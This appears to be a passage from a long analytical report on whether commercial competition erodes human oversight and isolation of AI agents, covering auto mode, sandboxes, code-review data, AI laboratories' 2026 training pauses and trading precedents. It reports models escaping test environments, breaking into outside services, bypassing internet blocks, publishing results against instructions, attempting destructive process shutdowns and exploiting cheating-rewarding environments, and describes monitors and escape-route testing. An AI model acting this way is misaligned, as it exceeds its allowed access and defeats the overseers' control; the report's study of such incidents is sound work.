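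Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, five months after launching it as an option. At launch, an administrator had to approve its use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. Large business customers could delay the change, and their administrators can still turn auto mode off.

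### How a sandbox increases autonomy

Companies can also reduce the number of prompts by limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox that the company added to Claude Code. The agent can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to servers the user allows. The operating system enforces both limits on the agent and any programs it starts. Each limit depends on the other. A hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if the network were open, or tamper with the computer to gain network access if its access to files were unrestricted.

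Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. Without a sandbox, the agent may need permission to edit a file, run the test, edit a second file and run the test again. In a sandbox, these actions can't damage anything outside the folder, so the agent does them all without asking and stops only if it needs something from a new website. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

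A sandbox therefore makes an agent both more isolated and more autonomous. For work that fits inside the folder, such as repairing a test, a firm can get much of an integrated agent's speed without connecting the agent to anything. This doesn't work for paying an invoice, because the payment has to reach someone outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Practical problems also led Anthropic to loosen the isolation of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and operating system, so the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved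 out some connections to other tools, because they were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine updated.

Anthropic thinks moving the main program weakened security very little, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can reach. Reliability was reason enough to make both changes, even without competitive pressure. Some business customers also complained about the isolation itself, because their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

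### Whether integration pays

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

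The company reached its target. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because other things had also changed, He et al. compared developers who adopted AI with other developers in the same month. They estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came over months of use. They think this result is close to a best case, because the company put no limit on spending and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

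The number of pull requests across the whole company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the total and the unreviewed share are measured from roughly the same starting point, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. But the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, because the total grew and the unreviewed share rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. As Gwern's argument predicts, it responded to the human bottleneck by letting more work bypass reviewers.

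This did the company no obvious harm. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes did not get an unusual number of quick fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data would not reveal security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. A manager with the same figures would have seen the gain in speed immediately but any harm only later, if at all.

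Light review is common elsewhere too. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had received no comment or review from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a more mixed pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably cause it. The review rate for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

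Writing more code is also very different from selling more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They measured commits (saved bundles of code changes), then tracked the gains through to finished releases.

| AI tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types | 40% |
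| Also agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Also agents that work alone on an assigned task | 180% |

The number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. The usual comparison of 180 per cent with 30 per cent is slightly unfair, however. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. For the other two kinds of tool, the comparison is 140 per cent with 30 per cent.

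Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people who still have to review, test and launch the software. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple illustration with equal weights, let *X* be the AI's output and *H* the human effort that completes it, both starting at 1. With that elasticity, final output is

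(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* doubles and *H* stays the same, final output rises by 21 per cent. If *X* becomes infinite, output rises by 26 per cent. The first doubling therefore produces about four-fifths of the possible gain from *X*, and after that only a change in *H*, the human part, can add much.

A firm that integrates coding agents but keeps its reviewers therefore gains a moderate advantage, which a more cautious competitor might survive. The larger gains go to a firm that finds a way to do without them. Demirer and colleagues also found no increase in the total use of new apps in four large marketplaces, although the number of apps had grown. If the extra releases don't attract more users, a rival that produces them takes few customers from other firms, and competitive pressure is weaker than the rise in output suggests.

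McKinsey's survey covers a wider range of industries. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. That figure covers every kind of AI and every size of organisation, so it doesn't measure the return on agents at the large firms that adopted them.

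Flat profits are compatible with strong competition. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs by the same amount, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, leaving none with a higher profit. A firm that had not adopted AI could still have lost money. The survey can't distinguish this possibility from the simpler one that many agents have not yet paid for themselves. About 20 per cent of respondents told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

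### Inside the laboratories

AI laboratories use their own systems more intensively than most customers do. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was writing most of the company's code, over 80 per cent in most reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck, which the company described as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Auto mode was already the default for everyone at Anthropic who used Claude Code.

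In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the speed of the rise is more convincing than the exact percentage. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities at OpenAI.

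AI laboratories probably feel the pressure to integrate AI before their customers do. A laboratory can use a new model before selling it, and faster research helps it build the next one, so a small advantage may grow. Most research steps also depend on earlier ones, so adding reviewers doesn't speed up the work. Rivals can't easily observe each other's internal use, which makes mutual restraint harder.

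Laboratories also have some protection that ordinary firms lack, because their staff know how the models fail and can build monitoring around them. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If employees intervened less because the results were better, they had a good reason to loosen control. But the incidents that led laboratories to pause some of their own systems in 2026 suggest that serious dangers can go undetected even when a system does ordinary work well.

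### The case that markets reward caution

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition will make firms give up control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread because companies had to reorganise their work around them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, firms must first show that a system is reliable. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling it to become a larger part of people's jobs. This involves much more than approving each action, and includes audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs.

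The commercial argument for safeguards is that a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. If an agent sends out wrong refunds or deletes a customer's records, the firm that deployed it has to pay for the damage and may lose the customer. On this view, a competitor that dropped its safeguards would take on a liability, and more careful firms would have no reason to copy it.

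Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by neglecting safety. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all did so, because the harm fell on passengers, workers and customers who had trouble judging the danger. These races ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs of that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI races to occur in particular industries and recommend rules suited to each one. They leave military AI out of this analysis. In the invented game, making each developer bear all the harm from its own accidents had a similar effect to regulation in those industries.

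Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped determine which companies succeeded or failed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the employee supposed to be watching the road was looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously and had a better safety record, became the market leader.

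They are probably right, at least about Cruise, though General Motors also blamed cost and competition. But Waymo succeeded with cars that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, which makes them some of the most autonomous machines the public uses. The market rewarded the company that was most careful about when to integrate, not one that isolated its system. Uber's accident also shows that a human on the loop may provide little protection once that person's attention drifts, as the attention of Anthropic's testers did.

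Car crashes are public, investigators can usually establish the cause, and a regulator can take away a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harms are much harder to trace to one product and companies have felt less pressure to prevent them. Office agents fall somewhere between the two. Everyone can see what went wrong if an agent deletes a database, but if it writes a security flaw that a thief exploits two years later, the firm may never connect the loss with its decision to stop reviewing the agent's code.

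Anthropic's 2026 data on agent failures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Anthropic describes an agent used inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another tried to shut down about two thousand running processes, which would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode blocked both attempts. A company that regularly suffered such accidents would have a strong commercial reason to prevent them.

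Anthropic also examined customers' sessions that its safety systems had flagged as possibly harmful. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious damage that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4 per cent. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so the rates in ordinary use must be far lower. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

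Business customers who used auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests. If the automatic check is safer and faster than a person clicking through prompts, companies will probably adopt it without help from regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly count this as support for their argument. But firms gave up nothing to get this protection, whereas the software company that He and colleagues studied had to choose between careful human review and speed, and it gradually gave up the review. Commercial pressure seems to favour cheap, quick safeguards much more than strict isolation, which makes every action wait for a person.

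### How much control workers want

Employees may also resist handing over control, even if their employers would benefit. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about the tasks in their jobs. The workers wanted AI to automate 46 per cent of the tasks, often to free their time for more valuable work. They also rated how much human involvement each task should have, from one (the AI does everything) to five (the task depends on a person throughout).

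In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership, the middle of the scale. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary. They wanted something closer to the middle steps between isolation and full autonomy. Few were asking for an isolated adviser, since an equal partner would presumably need access to the same files and tools as the worker.

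Workers do not usually decide how much authority their employer gives an AI system. Their preferences will matter most where they have scarce skills, a strong union or a professional body that sets the rules. They may also want to stay involved in a task for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as enjoying the work or fearing the loss of their job. Preferences can also change with use. Many programmers, who have had more control over their AI agents than most employees will ever get, have turned off the approval prompts.

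## When AI laboratories restricted their own systems in 2026

While many programmers were turning off approval prompts in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting what some of their own models could access. If competition quickly ends isolation, one would expect these restrictions to have been brief and narrow, and the companies to have dropped them once they became expensive.

Three sets of incidents led to most of the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot during training, although its environment should have had no internet access.

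### Dates, lengths and conditions

Many of the restrictions applied to reinforcement learning. Several depended on evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its makers intend.

| Company | What it restricted | Reason | Length | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks (disclosed 20 July) | The model acted outside its limits | OpenAI gave no dates | Better training, new tests and monitoring of whole sessions |
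| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run (restarted 28 August) | The same | More than two weeks | More evidence of alignment and new security requirements |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release (7 August to 3 September) | Astra's hacking ability | Up to 27 days | The safeguards that OpenAI's own rules require |
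| OpenAI | Live internet access during training of its most advanced models (before 20 September) | The Hugging Face breach | Still in force on 18 November | Safeguards that OpenAI considers adequate |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models (from 20 September) | A model reached the internet during training | 11 days | Additional safeguards that OpenAI is confident in |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open-ended | OpenAI's safety standards |
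| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments (April) | Some environments rewarded cheating | About a month | A new review of every repaired environment |
| Anthropic | Security tests of unreleased models (after the July incidents) | The three breaches | Over by 31 August | Stronger sandboxes, live monitoring and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning (after the July incidents) | The three breaches | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Manual review or better monitoring |
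| Anthropic | Live internet access in internal tests (announced 9 October) | Models misused real websites | Open-ended | Evidence that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

### OpenAI from July to early September

The first case on the list concerns a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some employees were already using it when it began to fail in ways the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

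In one case the model published its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only inside the company. The results were for a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Six later record entries cited them, and one of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. OpenAI had therefore given a useful research idea to a competitor's model. A laboratory has selfish reasons to contain its systems, even if it doesn't care about harm to outsiders.

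OpenAI withdrew the model, trained it to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The company then replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Employees regained limited access several weeks before the public heard about this. By then, OpenAI was relying on monitoring instead of withdrawal and was already adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

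The Hugging Face breach led to much wider restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped its most advanced models from running code in its research clusters and from using tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored limited code execution "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It continued smaller training runs but delayed the largest one it had planned.

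OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its own rules required. This may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still intended to release Astra. The model came out 27 days after the August announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

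OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large training run on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Ten days earlier, small-scale training was continuing and the large run was on hold. This order fits the competition argument, because a company under competitive pressure would probably free its most valuable work first. But OpenAI may have secured one large environment before many small ones, and it had promised to move safety and alignment research into the new environments before other work.

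OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not need to end the hold to make the September release.

OpenAI had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. It based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that customers' versions have, did so in 56 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. The improvement does not seem to have carried over fully to the next version. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

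### How the September pause ended

When a model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI had been running its large training run again for 23 days. Its new security requirements had not been enough. This time the company stopped far more. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), quoted its promise to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training it.)

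OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed. The company concluded that none of the routes to the internet was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors.

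Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not checked the fixes.

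According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company had removed live internet access and built an "offline world" for its models before 20 September. The model that caused the pause had found a way out of this offline world. OpenAI ended the pause after 11 days but kept the isolation, which much of the press presented as a new policy when the company announced the restart on 23 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the rule as still in force on 18 November, at least 59 days after it began.

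The offline world is a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. OpenAI's models can search it, browse it and learn to use applications without accessing a real website. They still have coding tools and can act in long sequences, so on the scale from isolation to integration they are agents confined to a sandbox rather than advisers.

OpenAI has published no measurable standard for restoring live access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company will keep the block until it feels its safeguards are adequate. In its November statement, OpenAI also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time.

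### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic began slowing some of its work before its first public incident. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring, staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them. Some environments rewarded models for cheating, and others set tasks that models could not complete honestly. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after repairs.

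Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet fixed security goals before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. As part of this effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it.

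Anthropic restricted its own systems in April because it was worried that well-funded attackers would try to steal its Mythos model, and that its own use of agents had outgrown its security. A company that reacted only to bad publicity would have had no reason to do so then. Both dangers threatened Anthropic as well as other people. This fits the invented two-developer game, in which a developer isolates more readily when it bears more of the harm from an accident.

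After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It resumed both after adding a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of this had restarted by 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) concluded that both laboratories were slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping.

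On 9 October Anthropic announced that it was tightening its rules again by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It had found more cases of Claude models misusing real websites during tests, including government sites, though it judged these much less serious than the earlier breaches. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company moved some public tests offline and gave up others altogether. A developer that gives up such tests learns less about how its model will behave on the live web.

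### What the restrictions cost

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not quantify either. It did report that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal between kinds of work.

If a research project consists entirely of monitored work and the company can't get more computing power, 70 days of work takes 84. That two-week delay is as long as OpenAI's August pause, and it recurs with every ten weeks of work. The real delay is probably smaller because OpenAI does not monitor all its internal model use this way (Heath 2026, *Will Anthropic slow down?*). Still, the permanent safeguard could easily delay research more than the pause that attracted so much attention.

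Even if monitoring added the full 20 per cent, it would slow an agent far less than putting a person back into every decision. In the earlier bottleneck example, it would lengthen the agent's three-minute cycle to 3.6 minutes, compared with 33 minutes when an employee was involved. This may be why both companies ended their pauses by adding monitors. People still occasionally have to respond to the monitors' alerts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's system automatically pauses a task if an alert remains unresolved after 30 minutes, but OpenAI's August post says that staff are expected to pause it.

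How much isolating a training system hinders a company depends on what the company disconnects. OpenAI says that its models don't need the live internet for training or for most tests, but its researchers need to reach the computers on which the models train. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek report on the October announcement, describes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer's complaint that nearly every time he posted about sandboxes, five to ten people told him to just unplug the models. He answered that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which draw on many tools and resources.

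OpenAI's experience shows why a laboratory might be tempted to stop short of complete disconnection. After July it removed many of its models' possible routes to the internet but kept some services for logging, measurement and checking users' identities. The agents that later tested its defences found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and OpenAI responded with repairs and tighter restrictions.

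According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, believed that fully separating AI data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His objection is close to the competition argument, because the burden would matter less if every rival accepted it.

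Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions lost customers or revenue in its posts about the restrictions, which is weak evidence that there were none. Most of the restrictions applied to models that were not yet on sale, while existing products stayed on the market. Any commercial damage from the delays would appear months later, when customers compared a laboratory's next model with a rival's. By then it would be hard to separate the effect of the pause from other differences between the models.

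Private ownership may also have helped. Heath, writing about Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public, suspects that the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly traded when it announced its August restrictions. Shareholders who can sell at once may be less patient than private investors, although they might also punish a company for another breach.

### What rivals did in the meantime

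Competitors continued their work while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. The name of DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 suggests a date of 13 August, during that pause. In the same month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users.

A delay of a few weeks evidently did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from competing at the front of the field. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and described it as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same month, while some of its higher-risk training environments may still have been out of use.

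But the products released in this period were more integrated than earlier ones. Astra's customers got a model for long, complex work, although OpenAI let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities and warned that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. In October, Anthropic cut its evaluations off from the live internet while preparing to extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

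The two companies had reasons for treating development and products differently. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, whereas customers get one that has. A saved copy of the web can also replace the real one for a model that is learning to browse, but not for a customer who wants to book a flight. The companies kept isolation for training, where it interfered less with what the model had to do. OpenAI's offline world even helps prepare models to work as agents on the live web later.

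### How much weight the cases can bear

The competition argument predicts most of this record fairly well. The broadest pause lasted 11 days, and the longest restrictions left the companies free to train and sell their models. No company responded to the incidents by offering its customers a disconnected adviser. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that market pressure would partly determine how long the new efforts lasted and how robust they were.

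OpenAI reacted more strongly to the September incident than to the July one, which is hard to explain if rivalry wore down each restriction. It stopped nearly all work with tools on its best models. It then used a lot of computing power to attack its own defences before it restarted, and kept its training offline. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned release, a more direct commercial sacrifice than delaying an experiment. Anthropic also restricted more in October than in August.

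Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. According to Axios, she thinks laboratories don't need a delay of any fixed length, only "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, a short pause can be a success. But the company itself decides when it has had enough time, and the September incident suggests that OpenAI judged this wrongly in August. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said that month that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI had resumed its largest run by the end of August.

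Both companies could risk stopping for a while partly because they could reverse the decision. OpenAI could restart whenever it chose, unlike a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, which can never restart. If Anthropic or another competitor had started to pull far ahead, OpenAI could have shortened its pause, losing a few weeks at most. A laboratory willing to lose a few weeks might still refuse to isolate its systems for years.

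The two companies' restrictions also overlapped. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and in August both were holding back some of their training, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by acting alone. OpenAI's 11 days in September come closest to a pause by a single company, but they are too short to show what would happen to a laboratory that kept its models isolated while all its competitors went ahead. In August, Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from an industry-wide arrangement, and called for such an arrangement as soon as possible.

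Two companies are a very small sample, and nearly everything known about their restrictions comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has not given the dates when it withdrew and restored its model for long tasks, or the criteria it used to judge the large training run ready to resume. The record is also likely to favour the optimistic reading, because a laboratory gains some credit by announcing a pause but has little reason to disclose that it considered one and decided against it for fear of falling behind.

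Both companies have also tied their longest restrictions to present conditions. OpenAI justifies offline training by the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Anthropic will restore live access for its evaluations once it trusts its safeguards. Their choice will be harder if a competitor restores live access first and its models start improving faster.

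## Precedents from financial trading and industrial networks

The restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to show whether a company can keep its systems isolated for years while its rivals connect theirs. Financial firms and industrial plants have faced similar choices for decades. Traders had to decide whether to let computers trade without human approval, and plant operators whether to connect their machinery to outside networks.

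### Why the fastest trader wins

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. Computers have since taken over almost completely. Automation benefited investors by making trading cheaper, but it also started a contest in speed. That is why Gwern, as well as Sotala and Yampolskiy, used trading as an example of pressure to remove people.

The contest arises from the business of market makers, firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share and profit from the small gap between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share in London at £10.00, and trading elsewhere then pushes the price up to £10.02. Until it withdraws the offer, anyone can buy at £10.00 and immediately resell for 2p more. The market maker rushes to cancel, other firms rush to buy, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time, in the order they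 arrive. Economists call trading on such outdated prices latency arbitrage. Latency is the short delay before a signal arrives and a computer reacts to it.

One firm wins this race even if all of them see the news at the same moment and have the same equipment. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives the odds for a market maker that is one of *N* equally fast firms reacting to the news. The other *N* − 1 firms all try to take its offer, so the market maker loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. With six firms, it loses five times out of six.

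Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied one such opportunity, which appears when the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago before the price of a fund that tracks the same index moves in New York. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to catch these opportunities without making them smaller or rarer, and this single trade was still worth about $75 million a year.

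Ordinary market records leave out the losers of these races because a failed order changes nothing. To include them, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used every message, including failed ones, that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015. There were on average 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies' shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 22 per cent of all trading in these shares took place in races.

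A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal. That is at least 25,000 times the usual winning margin, so a firm that made an employee approve each purchase would never win. People were already too slow for the Chicago trade in 2005, and the huge increase in speed since then has come from firms competing to have faster machines.

The average race was worth about £2. But 537 races a day in each of 100 shares add up to roughly £27 million a year on one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. To stay ahead, firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges. Budish and his co-authors regard much of this spending as waste, because a firm that gets faster mostly takes profits from one that hasn't.

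Slow investors have nevertheless survived. The races cost about 0.0042 per cent of the value traded, or £42 on a trade of £1 million. A pension fund that plans to hold its shares for ten years can easily afford that and let a committee spend a week on the decision. Firms outside the leading six supplied 58 per cent of the offers that racers took, although they took only about 20 per cent themselves. Competition removed people from trading where the fastest response wins everything, but they still make the decisions that depend more on judgement than on speed.

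### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 an American broker, Knight Capital, lost over $460 million because of faulty trading software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, begins its account in 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Two years later, Knight moved the function that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the old code.

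In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started Power Peg instead of the new program. It did not register that customers' orders had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 small customer orders, and ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion.

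Knight had people on the loop, but they did not help much. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them. The main tool for monitoring risk gave no automatic alerts, so someone had to watch it, and it did not display the limits that person was supposed to enforce. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

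After the accident, the SEC's remedies dealt with software testing, emergency plans and limits that block orders automatically, rather than human approval of each trade, which would have been far too slow. At one second per trade, one person would have needed 46 days without sleep to review Knight's 4 million trades. Approving the 212 customer orders instead would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with them.

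An automatic limit could have worked much better. The account that collected the mistaken positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second. A working limit would barely have slowed Knight's normal trading, just as auto mode slows Claude Code's users much less than approving every command does.

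The SEC had required brokers to have such controls since 2011, and Knight's $12 million penalty was its first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013). Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its systems mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could fail in a similar way. It merged with another trading firm within a year of the 2012 disaster. The industry kept automating after a loss large enough to threaten a company's survival, though more carefully.

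### Rules that make speed less valuable

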